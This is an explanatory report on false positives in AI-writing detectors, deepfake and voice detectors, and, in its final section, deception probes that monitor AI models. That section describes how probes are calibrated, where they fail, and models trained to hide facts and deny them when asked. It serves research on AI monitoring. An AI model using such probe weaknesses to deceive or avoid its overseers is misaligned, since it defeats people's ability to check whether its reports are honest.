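When a teacher accuses a student of using AI, often only the student knows who wrote the text. The evidence on real accusations comes from surveys, rulings and news reports, and most of it does not establish whether the accusation was correct.

### What students and teachers report

The most widely quoted figure comes from Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that studies children's use of technology. *The Dawn of the AI Era* (Madden, Calvin and colleagues, 2024) reports on the non-profit's online survey of 1,045 teenagers aged 13 to 18 and their parents. The polling firm Ipsos ran the survey in spring 2024 and recruited extra respondents to include 250 Black and 300 Latino teenagers.

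Klein (2024) reported in Education Week that about 10% of the teenagers surveyed said their work had been wrongly identified as AI-generated. The share was 20% among Black teenagers, 10% among Latino teenagers and 7% among white teenagers. With 250 Black respondents, the sampling error for their share is about five percentage points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

Klein writes that these teenagers "were falsely accused", but nobody checked whether the accusations were false. Axios' *Teens embrace genAI, but parents are out of the loop* (2024) words the finding more carefully, as something the teenagers say happened. Some may have used AI and denied it, and others may honestly disagree with a teacher about whether a chatbot's suggestions count as AI writing. In the same survey, 40% of teenagers had used generative AI for school assignments, and 46% of those did not have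 the teacher's permission the last time they did so. The share reporting a false accusation could also be too low, because a teacher who marks down a suspicious essay may never tell the student why.

The gap between Black and white teenagers is also hard to attribute to software. According to Klein, about 79% of the teenagers who reported a false accusation also had their work put through a detector. The teachers of the remaining fifth or so apparently relied on their own judgement. Teachers who did use a detector may already have suspected the student, and they may check one group's essays more often than another's.

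Differences in AI use don't explain the gap well either. Among teenagers who had used generative AI, 59% of Black, 57% of Latino and 47% of white respondents had used it for homework. Yet Latino teenagers reported false accusations half as often as Black teenagers did.

Newer surveys mostly cover AI use and worries about AI. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that 70% of American teenagers use AI for schoolwork. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) cites the UK Higher Education Policy Institute's 2026 survey, which found that 94% of undergraduates use generative AI for assessed work. The share who put AI-generated text straight into their submissions rose from 3% in 2024 to 12% in 2026.

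Studiosity, a company that promotes an alternative to policing AI use, ran a student survey with the pollster YouGov in 2026. It found that 75% of students who use AI, and 81% of international students, are stressed about false accusations. A commenter from the company gave these figures in reply to *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026). Some of these students may have feared a correct accusation, since the question concerned students who use AI.

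*The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* cites a 2024 survey in which two-thirds of American teachers said they used detectors regularly. Newsday reports that in a survey of college professors published in January 2026, 73% had dealt with academic integrity issues involving students' use of AI.

### Two students in American courts

The accusation against Orion Newby at Adelphi became final in 17 days and was not undone for almost another 14 months. Newby, who is autistic, wrote an essay in November 2024 with help from a tutor in Adelphi's support programme, which costs $5,000 a semester. His professor gave the essay a zero, met him on November 20 and reported him the same day.

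The report relied on Turnitin's score and the professor's judgement that the essay lacked the voice of Newby "or any college student". The professor wrote that Newby had admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant. Newby says he told the professor that a tutor had helped him with grammar. His parents got the two favourable scores from ZeroGPT and Grammarly's detector.

Adelphi's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible on December 3. The next day the professor emailed Newby that he had expected the officer's team to make its own decision, but that the system seemed to treat a student as responsible by default unless the student contested the claim again. Newby appealed on December 5, and the same officer denied the appeal two days later. A second offence could have led to expulsion, so the family sued.

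New York courts give private universities wide discretion, so Marber had to decide only whether Adelphi had acted arbitrarily or broken its own rules. She ruled that the professor's email undermined the accusation and that the officer had failed to consider the two favourable detector results. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice, and letting the officer review his own decision made the appeal meaningless. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* states that the court found Newby had not used AI, which goes beyond the ruling.

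Two detector scores that rate a text as human-written are weak evidence of innocence, because detectors also miss AI text. But a university that relies on one tool's score can hardly justify ignoring contrary scores from two others.

Haishan Yang, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, lost a comparable case in October 2025. According to the law firm Steptoe, the university expelled Yang over alleged AI use in a doctoral exam. The professor argued that the answers didn't match Yang's earlier writing and contained ideas the class had not covered. A federal court dismissed the complaint because Yang had received detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal. Both this case and Newby's were decided on procedure, so the outcomes don't show whether either student used AI.

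Some students win without going to court. A student at the University of Houston-Downtown successfully appealed an F for allegedly AI-generated work, according to Wallace's *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (2026). Students who sue may have to give up their privacy. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) concerns a student who cannot sue as "Jane Doe", so a search for the student's name may bring up the accusation long after the case ends.

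A university has a stronger case if anyone can check its evidence. Ali (2026), in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme*, reports that a Dubai court upheld a student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis, citing fabricated references. A reader can look up whether a cited work exists, though one that can't be found may be a real reference that the student garbled.

### Complaints to the ombudsman in England and Wales

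Students in England and Wales can take a complaint to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator. On 15 July 2025, it published six case summaries about alleged AI use, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool*.

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes one of these cases, in which Turnitin flagged an international student's assignment as containing a high percentage of AI-generated text. The university held an oral examination (viva) on the work and then convened a misconduct panel, which found the student guilty of using AI and of colluding with another person. The student had to retake the module and write a reflective essay on academic integrity, and lost 10% from their overall degree mark.

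The university said that the student had admitted in the viva to translating and paraphrasing with AI, but the transcript contained no such admission. The student had said they used Google to find synonyms because English was not their first language. The university also had not asked for notes and drafts, although its own procedures required it to, or considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The ombudsman told it to reconsider the allegations from the start.

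Aformeziem uses this case as an example of detectors failing international students, but leaves out the collusion finding. The ombudsman considered that finding reasonable because the student had received more help than the proofreading policy allowed. The ombudsman did not decide whether Turnitin's flag was wrong.

A second international student received a mark of zero after a Turnitin flag and an unconvincing viva. The student said they no longer remembered the work well because so much time had passed since submission, and that they had thought Grammarly was allowed for someone writing in a second language. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator upheld the complaint. The university had not shown the student any of its evidence before the viva, and had asked questions about the subject but not about how the student had written the assignment.

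A third student, who is autistic, had an earlier essay flagged by the same software, and the university accepted that the student had written it. When the software flagged another essay, a panel compared that essay with the student's other work and gave it zero. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator said the panel had not relied on the detector alone, but had not shared some of its comparison material or properly considered the student's plans and notes. When the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct. A second flag on the same person adds little evidence if the tool reacts to that person's usual style.

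Not every complaint succeeded. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator did not uphold one from a student who had told the examiners in a viva that AI had helped write their dissertation, but had not declared this on the submission form.

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator's *Casework note* says that complaints about AI remain few and that students who receive light penalties may be less likely to complain, so the six published summaries can't show how often universities get these cases wrong. The note also says that the university must show, on the balance of probability, that the student did what it alleges, and that the student does not have to disprove it. The university should share any detector report in advance and consider whether it is holding a disability or a second language against the student.

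"Balance of probability" means more likely than not, which is a much lower standard than the 91% probability that follows from treating a false accusation as ten times as bad as a miss. A university could follow every step in the note and still punish a fair number of innocent students.

### Thousands of referrals at one university

Australian Catholic University registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents described in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025). Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called the figures "substantially overstated". She said that the university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

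These numbers are hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals concerned AI, only about 600 concerned anything else. If cases unrelated to AI made up half of the confirmed breaches, there were at most about 1,200 confirmed breaches. Another 1,500 referrals were dismissed, which leaves more than half with some other outcome. Either many cases ended informally or remained open, or the two sides were counting different things. Neither a dismissal nor a confirmed breach proves whether a student broke the rules.

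Madeleine, a 22-year-old in the final year of a nursing degree, was one of the accused. She received the first email during a hospital placement, while she was applying for graduate jobs. ACU took six months to clear her, during which her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this is partly why no hospital offered her a graduate position, which most employers in the field require.

Turnitin attributed 84% of a paramedic student's essay to AI. The student sent the university dozens of pages of evidence and asked what evidence it had besides the Turnitin report. The university sent back the original essay, which was the same report without the highlighting.

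Australian Catholic University (ACU) had told lecturers in its staff guidance, *Identifying AI use in misconduct cases*, not to refer a student based on Turnitin's score alone. Broadley said the university immediately dismissed any case that rested only on the score, which implies lecturers were referring such cases anyway. Emails and documents obtained by the Australian broadcaster ABC indicate that the university regularly relied on Turnitin's report alone. ACU stopped using the detector in March 2025, more than a year after it learned of problems with it.

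### Writers without a right of appeal

A freelance writer accused of using AI has no equivalent of the university rules that a student can point to. Sally McGraw, the ghostwriter whose sample several detectors flagged, had more than 20 years' experience. She told NPR that she assured the client she had written it herself, then let the matter drop because the job was minor. The client did not have to prove anything, and McGraw had nobody else to complain to.

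A published writer may be publicly accused of using AI. After researchers used Pangram to label three Wall Street Journal opinion pieces as AI-generated, James Taranto, an editor at the paper, ran them through Pangram's website. Requarth's *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* quotes his results. The first piece came out as fully human, the second as 44% AI and the third as fully AI. When Taranto checked the researchers' database, it labelled the first and third "mixed" and only the second "AI". The second piece's writer said he doesn't use AI at all, though friends comment on his drafts.

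The two checks may have used different versions of Pangram, so Taranto went too far in concluding that these results discredit any accusation based on it. But an accusation is hard to answer if neither side can reproduce the result behind it. More writers may soon have this problem, since the newsletter platform Substack is partnering with Pangram to let readers scan posts, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

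Publishers can also act on suspicions raised outside their own screening. Northeastern University's *Book publishing’s AI panic is here* (2026) recounts that Hachette withdrew a forthcoming horror novel in March 2026 after people online accused its author of using AI. The author denied it and blamed an acquaintance who had edited the book. If that is true, the book did contain AI text, but the accusers blamed the wrong person.

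### Proving how a text came about

Asking for drafts months after an assignment began favours students who happened to save their work. A student who writes in an online editor with a version history can produce drafts in minutes, but one who types over a single file, or drafts on paper and throws the pages away, may have nothing to show. A student who planned the essay in another language may have notes that the panel can't read. Universities could reduce this problem by telling students before an assignment begins to keep their drafts.

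ACU's integrity officers asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended. The paramedic student said officers had no right to students' search histories, but that students facing the cost of repeating a unit would hand them over anyway. Besides the research for an essay, a search history can reveal an illness or a pregnancy.

A viva can show that a student understands an essay, but someone who understands the subject may still have had AI write it. An honest student may also freeze or forget, and anxiety, a language barrier or a speech difficulty makes that more likely. The autistic student in the ombudsman's case, who was also recently bereaved, could not attend a panel.

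International students also risk losing the right to stay in the country, because a student visa usually depends on continued enrolment. A suspension that makes a domestic student miss one term may force an international student to leave.

People may also change how they write to avoid suspicion, as McGraw did, but students often have less freedom to vary their wording. One ACU student complained online about being suspected of using AI to write down a patient's heart rate, and asked how else to word it. A University of Melbourne tutor told the student union's publication, UMSU, that detectors tend to treat small inconsistencies as signs of human writing, although careful writers try to remove them.

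### Switching detectors off, or limiting them

According to Do, Vanderbilt explained its decision to disable Turnitin's detector by noting that it had put 75,000 papers through Turnitin in the previous year. At the 1% false positive rate the company claimed, about 750 would have been wrongly flagged. This is an upper estimate at that rate because it assumes that people wrote all 75,000 papers. Aformeziem lists other universities that have dropped AI detection, including UCLA and UC San Diego in 2024, Waterloo in Canada in September 2025 and Curtin in Australia in January 2026.

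Aformeziem wants British universities to stop using detectors as primary evidence until someone has independently validated them. Aformeziem relies heavily on the 2023 Stanford test and describes the tools as more likely to flag international students than any other group. The newer tests of Pangram and GPTZero do not support that claim for those two products, but the detector named in most of the university cases here is Turnitin.

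The University of Melbourne defends keeping Turnitin's AI detector in *Turnitin's AI writing detection tool*. It says that critics often have poor free tools in mind, and wrongly assume that a high score leads automatically to an allegation. Under its rules, Turnitin alone cannot substantiate misconduct. But tutors told the student union, UMSU, that they lack the resources to investigate properly. One said that the pay covers 30 minutes per essay, which leaves little time to read drafts or interview anyone.

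American law firms give universities similar advice. Steptoe recommends treating a flag as a lead to discuss with the student, who should be able to challenge the tool's reliability. LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026) adds that private schools in California must give an accused student notice and a chance to respond. It also recommends that someone uninvolved in the original decision hear any appeal.

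The European Union's AI Act of 2024 may also cover some detectors. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended to monitor and detect prohibited behaviour by students during tests. Software that watches candidates in an exam clearly fits, but a tool that screens essays written at home may not. High-risk systems must allow for human oversight, and people can ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on them. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

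### The case for keeping detectors

Undetected cheating also hurts people who did nothing wrong. When a course ranks its students or a scholarship has few places, an AI-written essay can push an honest student down the list. If employers stop trusting a degree, it becomes less useful to everyone who earned it honestly. In nursing or paramedicine, a graduate who cheated instead of learning may harm patients. Jim Samuel, who researches AI at Rutgers University, told Newsday that certainty about AI use is rarely possible, but that letting students get perfect grades with AI would be very counterproductive.

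Suspicion can continue after a university removes the software. ACU students were still posting about AI accusations six months after the university dropped Turnitin, and Yang's professor relied on style and content. Human readers also produce false positives, as the admissions officers did in the earlier experiment, and a tutor's intuition has no threshold that a university can set.

A good detector can also screen more text than people can. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, ran Pangram on 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers. Pangram gave 273 of them (28.2%) a score of 100%, meaning it flagged every section. Even if 1% of human-written papers got that score, they would account for at most 10 of the 273. The organisers caution that a score of 100% indicates substantial use of AI in many parts of a paper, not that AI wrote all of it. The 273 could still include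 papers in which AI only polished the text.

The main alternatives are supervised exams, oral defences and assignments submitted in stages. Charles Knight, commenting on Aformeziem's article, argues that universities avoid them because take-home essays are cheap to run, and that requiring notes or documentation does not work. Aformeziem concedes that the credible alternatives take more staff time per student.

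Using a detector fairly also takes staff time. CQUniversity's *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI* draws on Turnitin data and warns that a high score could reflect AI use that the student disclosed rather than misconduct. If more than half of assignments contain some AI writing, following up every flag properly may take a university as many staff hours as examining its students in person.

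## Audits of deepfake detectors

People cannot easily change their face or voice to avoid a false flag, the way a writer can change a sentence. If a deepfake detector reacts to how someone looks, it may repeatedly flag genuine pictures of that person. Researchers look for this by counting a detector's errors separately for each group of people.

### How an audit works

An auditor collects genuine and faked faces, sorts them by perceived gender, age and skin tone or race, and runs the detector on all of them at the same threshold. The genuine faces give each group's false positive rate (FPR), and the faked ones give its miss rate. A false positive discredits a real picture of someone, while a miss leaves someone exposed to a fake, such as a pornographic video with their face in it. A single accuracy figure can't show which error a group suffers.

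The group labels are partly guesswork, because auditors rarely ask the people in the pictures. In *AI-Face*, Lin, Santosh and colleagues (2024) used software to label most of a collection of more than 1.6 million images. Their skin-tone program finds the most common colour among the skin pixels and picks the nearest of ten standard shades, so dim light or a filter can move a face into another group. They trained a classifier to label gender and age. In two random samples, its gender labels matched the majority view of three people 91% and 92% of the time. That check did not cover the skin-tone labels.

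Random labelling errors usually make a gap between groups look smaller than it is, as wrong guesses about who is a native speaker do in tests of text detectors. Such errors distort results for small groups more easily. The three lightest skin shades make up 0.97% of AI-Face, so if the program wrongly put one in 200 of the other faces in that group, about half of the group would be mislabelled.

### Two groups with opposite problems

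Later audits often build on *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection* (Trinh and Liu, 2021). Trinh and Liu trained three detectors on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of 1,000 genuine and 4,000 manipulated videos, and tested them on photographs balanced by race and gender. They made the fakes by blending pairs of faces with the same race and gender labels, so each fake kept those labels. The table shows the results for Xception, a widely used image network, after extra training on blended images.

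| Perceived group | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 6.8% | 10.2% |
| White women | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| African men | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| African women | 13.3% | 9.9% |
| Asian men | 10.5% | 8.2% |
| Asian women | 22.4% | 7.3% |
| Indian men | 7.4% | 7.7% |
| Indian women | 13.5% | 7.0% |

The detector's false positive rate for Asian women was more than three times its rate for white men, but it missed fewer fakes of Asian women. Its false positive rate for African men was below the overall 11.4%, but it missed more fakes of them than of any other group. Its overall error rate was almost the same for men (9.8%) and women (9.9%), even though it wrongly flagged 7.7% of genuine samples of men and 14.0% of genuine samples of women.

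Because of these gaps, a flag is stronger evidence of a fake for some groups than for others. A faked picture of a white man was about 13 times as likely to be flagged as a genuine one, while for Asian women the ratio was only about four. An editor or judge who gives both flags the same weight will wrongly reject genuine pictures of Asian women more often than those of white men.

The extra training lowered the false positive rate for every group, but unevenly. Without it, Xception flagged 27.6% of genuine samples of white men and 28.7% of those of Asian women. The training cut the rate by three quarters for white men but by only about a fifth for Asian women, so nearly all of the gap between them appeared as the detector improved.

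### Newer benchmarks disagree about skin tone

Lin and colleagues trained 12 detectors on the AI-Face dataset and found that they flagged between 11% and 20% of the genuine faces in the test set as fake. The accuracy figures imply that the detectors missed no more than about 2.5% of the fakes, so they misclassified genuine faces at a much higher rate.

Lin and colleagues' main fairness measure is the larger of two gaps between groups: the gap in false positive rate or the gap in detection rate. Depending on the detector, it ranged from 2.6 to 19.9 percentage points by skin tone and from 5.4 to 47.5 points by age. Because the detectors missed few fakes overall, the largest gaps are probably in false positives. They report that the detectors wrongly flagged lighter-skinned faces and women's faces more often.

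Ezeakunne, Olabamipe and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Invariant Learning for Fair Deepfake Detection*, evaluated ten of the same detectors on the same data and found the reverse for skin tone. Darker faces had the highest FPRs, up to 33.0% for the EfficientNet-B4 network. But for that network they report FPRs that differ by 24.1 points across six groups of gender and skin tone, yet put the larger of the two gaps at 17.6 points, which is impossible if both figures describe the same test. It is therefore unclear whether lighter- or darker-skinned people get more false flags on AI-Face.

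The evidence on gender is cleaner, because Lin and colleagues also used a second collection, Casual Conversations v2, in which people stated their own gender. All its faces are genuine, so every error is a false positive. The 12 detectors wrongly flagged between 7% and 32% of the faces, and the rates for men and women differed by 0.6 to 7.6 percentage points. UnivFD, which had the smallest skin-tone gap on AI-Face, had both the highest false positive rate and the widest gender gap on Casual Conversations v2.

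Detection rates can also differ more between groups than false positive rates (FPRs) do. Brown and Russell (2026), in *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, compared 14 groups defined by gender and ethnicity. With the Xception detector, the highest and lowest FPRs were 5.3 points apart, while the highest and lowest detection rates were 15.4 points apart. The paper doesn't name the groups at either end. On another collection, with a type of fake that Xception had not seen in training, the detector was right only 41% of the time, and the gaps were 34.6 points for FPRs and 23.7 points for detection rates.

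Ding, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Bias, Aligning Distributions*, measured false positives in a standard detector on FaceForensics++. They added up the differences between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate, which came to 4.1 points for gender, 19.8 for race and 36.0 for combinations of gender and race. Such sums grow with the number of groups, so the last figure does not mean that any two groups were 36 points apart.

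*Fair Talking-Bench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark, is balanced across 48 groups defined by gender, race and age. It contains 2,964 genuine videos of people talking and 23,712 fakes made with eight generators. Only 291 of the genuine videos are in the test set, about 36 for each combination of gender and race, so one false flag changes a group's false positive rate by almost three percentage points.

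The benchmark has more data on missed fakes than on false positives. At a threshold meant to flag only 0.1% of genuine videos, the detector FTCN missed more fakes of women (69%) than of men (57%). At a threshold meant to flag 1% of genuine videos, it missed 11% of both.

The results by race also conflict here. In one comparison, detection accuracy was lowest for Black people with nearly every generator. Yet at the 0.1% setting, FTCN detected 45% of the fakes of Black people and 33% of the fakes of white people, though the margins of error overlap.

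Two other benchmarks report gaps in detector performance between ethnic groups without separating false positives from misses. In *TalkingHeadBench* (2025), accuracy was 81.6% for African American faces and 87.6% for white ones. In *BabelFake* (2026), the detector with the largest ethnic gap had an AUROC of 0.81 for white people and 0.75 for others.

### Which causes researchers have tested

The most common explanation for differences in error rates between groups is skewed training data. Trinh and Liu found that 62% of the genuine videos in FaceForensics++ showed white people and fewer than 5% showed African or Indian people. These shares are approximate, since pairs of their three annotators agreed on only 76% of the labels. About 59% of the fakes put a face onto someone of another race or gender, as did 65% of the blended images used for extra training. Most of the Asian women's faces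 in those blended images were put onto someone from another group. Trinh and Liu suspect that the detectors learned to associate Asian features with fakery, but they did not test this by retraining a detector on swaps within groups.

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of skewed data by training four detectors on a balanced set of videos and on a skewed set of the same size. With balanced training, the average gap between a group's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from 6.4 to 5.1 points for Xception and from 3.7 to 1.8 points for the best detector. It also fell for the other two, and for all four in a repeat with smaller sets.

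This supports the explanation, but all the comparisons used the same 291 genuine videos, and the margins of error are wide. One skewed set produced smaller FPR disparities than the balanced set for three of the four detectors, although it had less than a third as many videos.

Other tests suggest that balancing the groups in training solves only part of the problem. When Ezeakunne and colleagues showed a detector each group equally often during training, the worst gap shrank only from 17.2 to 14.3 points. Lin and colleagues found that more training data did not reliably narrow the gaps. A larger share of genuine faces narrowed them for most detectors, perhaps because the detectors then relied less on quirks of particular fakes.

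Ezeakunne and colleagues attribute the false positives to skin texture. They made heat maps of the parts of a picture that influenced a detector's verdict, and found that two detectors responded to broad areas of skin on genuine faces. This is weak evidence because the maps show only one picture per group, and the pattern was the same in every group, so it doesn't explain why some groups have more false positives. A direct test would change only the skin texture of a genuine face and check whether the detector's score changed.

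Camera quality may also matter. Cheap phones produce more noise and blur, and people with slow connections often send heavily compressed video. If detectors mistake these defects for signs of fakery, they will wrongly flag more people in poorer places. Lin and colleagues confirmed that blur and compression make detectors less accurate, but altering the images did not always widen the gaps between groups. None of these audits compares cameras, countries or incomes. Wu and colleagues found no significant racial differences in brightness or contrast, but only after evening out the brightness and removing the most extreme recordings, which would also remove much of the effect of a bad camera.

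### Voices

Audits of synthetic-speech detectors are fewer, but the main one measures false positives directly. *FairSSD* (2024) ran six detectors on genuine speech in 28 demographic sets drawn from a corpus of 1.7 million recordings. False positive rates were higher for men, for teenagers and people in their sixties, and for speakers with South Asian or Australian accents. The detectors were also unfair to people with speech impairments.

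The accent result only partly resembles the early findings on non-native writers, since most Australians speak English as their first language. The detectors may do worse on accents that were rare in their training data, but a retraining experiment would have to confirm that.

*Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites another study in which detectors were more accurate on women's voices, which is consistent with more false positives for men. Among audits of face detectors that report which gender gets more false positives, most find that women do. A bank that checks both face and voice could therefore wrongly reject more women at the face check and more men at the voice check. There is less evidence on language. *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* describes a study that covered gender, age, accent and language, but reports only its result on gender. *Towards Trustworthy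 Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) says that research on fairness in this field began only recently.

A more accurate detector would not help some people with a speech impairment. If a customer speaks through a device with a synthetic voice, a perfect detector would correctly flag the voice as synthetic, and a bank that treats every synthetic voice as fraud would still lock out that genuine customer.

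### When people call real footage fake

In October 2023, Israel's government published a photograph that it said showed the burned body of a baby killed in the Hamas attack. Someone ran it through a free detector, AI or Not, which labelled it AI-generated, and screenshots of the result spread online. Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the photograph and found no sign that AI had made it. The false positive hurt grieving families and misled people trying to learn what had happened.

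People also mistake real videos for deepfakes without using software. In early 2019, opponents of Gabon's president, Ali Bongo, said his New Year's video address was a deepfake because his face looked stiff and his eyes barely moved. Bongo had been out of public view for months after a stroke, which could explain both. Soldiers attempted a coup within a week. Later forensic tests found no evidence of manipulation. The danger here came from doubt about an apparently real video, although Trinh and Liu cite a Washington Post article on the episode as an example of the danger of synthetic media.

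In 2021, a prosecutor in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, accused Raffaela Spone of faking a video of a teenager vaping to get the girl thrown off a cheerleading team. A police officer had judged the video fake by looking at it. Prosecutors later dropped the deepfake claim because they could not prove it, though Spone still faced charges over anonymous messages. News outlets around the world had already named her as the mother who made deepfakes. The false accusation harmed Spone more than the girl in the video.

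Wrongful rejections in identity checks are harder to document, because a rejected customer may only see a request to try again. Brown and Russell warn that biased detectors could cut people off from banking and government services, but give no example of this happening.

### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage that deepfakes give to people caught on genuine recordings. As the public learns more about deepfakes, guilty people can more easily dismiss real evidence as fake.

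In a 2023 lawsuit over a fatal crash, Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that recorded statements by Elon Musk about the company's driver-assistance system were genuine, arguing that famous people like him are often targets of deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument. If she had accepted it, the dead driver's family would have had to prove that a public interview had really taken place.

False positives make such denials more convincing because a detector appears neutral, while a politician who says "that video is fake" has a motive to lie. The politician can also try several detectors and publish only the result that helps. If five tools each wrongly flag 5% of genuine videos and err independently, there is a 23% chance that at least one will flag a given genuine video. The chance is higher if the person in the video belongs to a group that detectors flag more often, so a witness from that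 group who films an assault on a relative is easier to discredit.

In experiments with American adults, the political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno found that politicians could regain some support by calling a written report of a scandal misinformation, but that this helped little when people had seen a video of the scandal. The experiments predate today's most realistic fakes, so video may now be easier to deny.

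### From benchmarks to banks, platforms and newsrooms

Almost all of these audits tested research models, usually on cropped faces and often at a default threshold of 0.5. A company may train its detector on different data and choose its own threshold. Trinh and Liu note that Microsoft trained its Video Authenticator on FaceForensics++, which research models also use. They did not test that product, so its error rates by group could be higher or lower than those in their table.

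Benchmark scores can also fall sharply under new conditions. Wu and colleagues ran 17 existing detectors on their new videos without retraining, and 15 had an AUROC below 0.72. Detectors trained on the new videos scored almost perfectly until the researchers tested them on genuine and fake videos of the same people. Xception's AUROC then fell from nearly 1 to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The detectors had probably learned to distinguish the people in the genuine videos from the people in the fakes. If so, gaps between groups on such a benchmark may partly reflect whose faces the researchers collected.

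A bank also faces a very different base rate from that of AI-Face, where about three quarters of the images are fake. Suppose only one in 1,000 selfies sent to open an account is fake. With an FPR of 1% and a detection rate of 90%, about 92% of the bank's flags would be wrong. Asking for another selfie may not help much, because it would show the same face through the same camera. A branch visit or a call with a trained employee would give the bank new evidence, but it costs more and is hardest for customers who live far away or cannot take time off work.

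Platforms screen far more videos than newsrooms do and can rarely check each flag as closely. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a platform that checks ten million genuine videos a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them. A newsroom can phone the person who filmed a video, ask for the original file and compare the scene with other footage. These checks work less well if the witness is in hiding or has deleted the original for safety.

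Banks could measure their own false positives by group. Staff have already confirmed many customers' identities in person, and if one of these customers takes a selfie in front of an employee, any flag on it would be a false positive.

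## Experiments on monitors of model behaviour

Researchers who test a lie detector on an AI model must first decide whether the model believed what it wrote. The false positive rate (FPR) they report depends on that decision as well as on the threshold. A bank, by contrast, can measure its false positives on customers whose identity its staff have confirmed.

### How a deception probe gets its threshold

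Much current work builds on a 2025 study by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, which trained probes on a model's internal activations to detect deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, and Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, use nearly the same recipe:

1. Take a plain statement of fact, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal.
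2. Insert it as the model's answer twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Record the activations, but leave out the last few words. At "The blue whale is the..." the answer is not yet true or false, so the probe has to learn from the effect of the instruction.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts from the activations which instruction the model received.
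5. Score a new answer by averaging the classifier's output over its tokens.
6. Run the probe on ordinary answers and set the threshold so that it flags 1% of them.

For the last step, Cooney and colleagues use answers to Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, and assume those answers are honest. The resulting 1% FPR applies only to similar text. If honest short stories score two standard deviations higher than Alpaca answers, their FPR would be 37%, assuming the same bell curves as in the earlier two-group example.

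Small details of calibration can also change a probe's measured detection rate. Apollo's probe detected 96% of lies in a set of role-playing scenarios, but Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent slip in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of single tokens, although the probe judges an answer by its average token score. With a threshold based on whole answers, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. The corrected threshold must have been stricter, so the original one probably flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers.

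Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to hide something, such as an assumption about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. On these models the Apollo-style probe had a median AUROC of 0.75, so its scores partly separated honest from dishonest answers. But at the Alpaca threshold its balanced accuracy was 0.52, barely above chance. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so it doesn't show whether the probe flagged almost nothing or flagged honest and dishonest answers alike.

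A probe can also give misleading results because of the text used to train it. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret value, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the true value and the answer the rules prescribe are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. Jayabahu tested two such probes on the same model and prompt, and both identified the value perfectly in conversations with allies. With rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.986 and the other 0.080, which is almost perfectly backwards. A company that checked its probe only on honest conversations could not tell which of the two kinds it had.

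### Honest answers in a dishonest role

Natarajan and colleagues give an example of a false positive from Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The model played a Boeing spokesperson who had to protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive asked whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes and failed to fix them promptly. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer. A probe trained with instructions about outright lies did not. The researchers suspect that the standard probe flags an answer as deceptive when the truth doesn't fit the role.

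The standard probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. Natarajan and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a similar detector mostly picked up whether the model was recalling facts or doing something else, such as writing science fiction. If today's probes share that weakness, novelists and companies that give a model a persona will get more false flags than people who ask it for facts.

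These examples don't give rates. The study's main measure is the AUROC. On questions that put a model under pressure to deny facts it knows, the standard probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing, and the best specialised probe scored 0.697, which is still poor. Natarajan and colleagues describe the improvement as a substantially lower false positive burden, but an AUROC doesn't give a false positive rate.

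The stronger result comes from training 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. Whoever writes those two instructions therefore strongly influences which honest behaviour the probe later flags.

No one seems to have published a false positive rate for honest mistakes alone, or for models that openly decline to reveal a secret they were told to keep. The models that Cooney and colleagues trained give a false answer when they deny having a secret. A model that replies "I can't discuss my instructions" says nothing false, so flagging it for lying would be a false positive.

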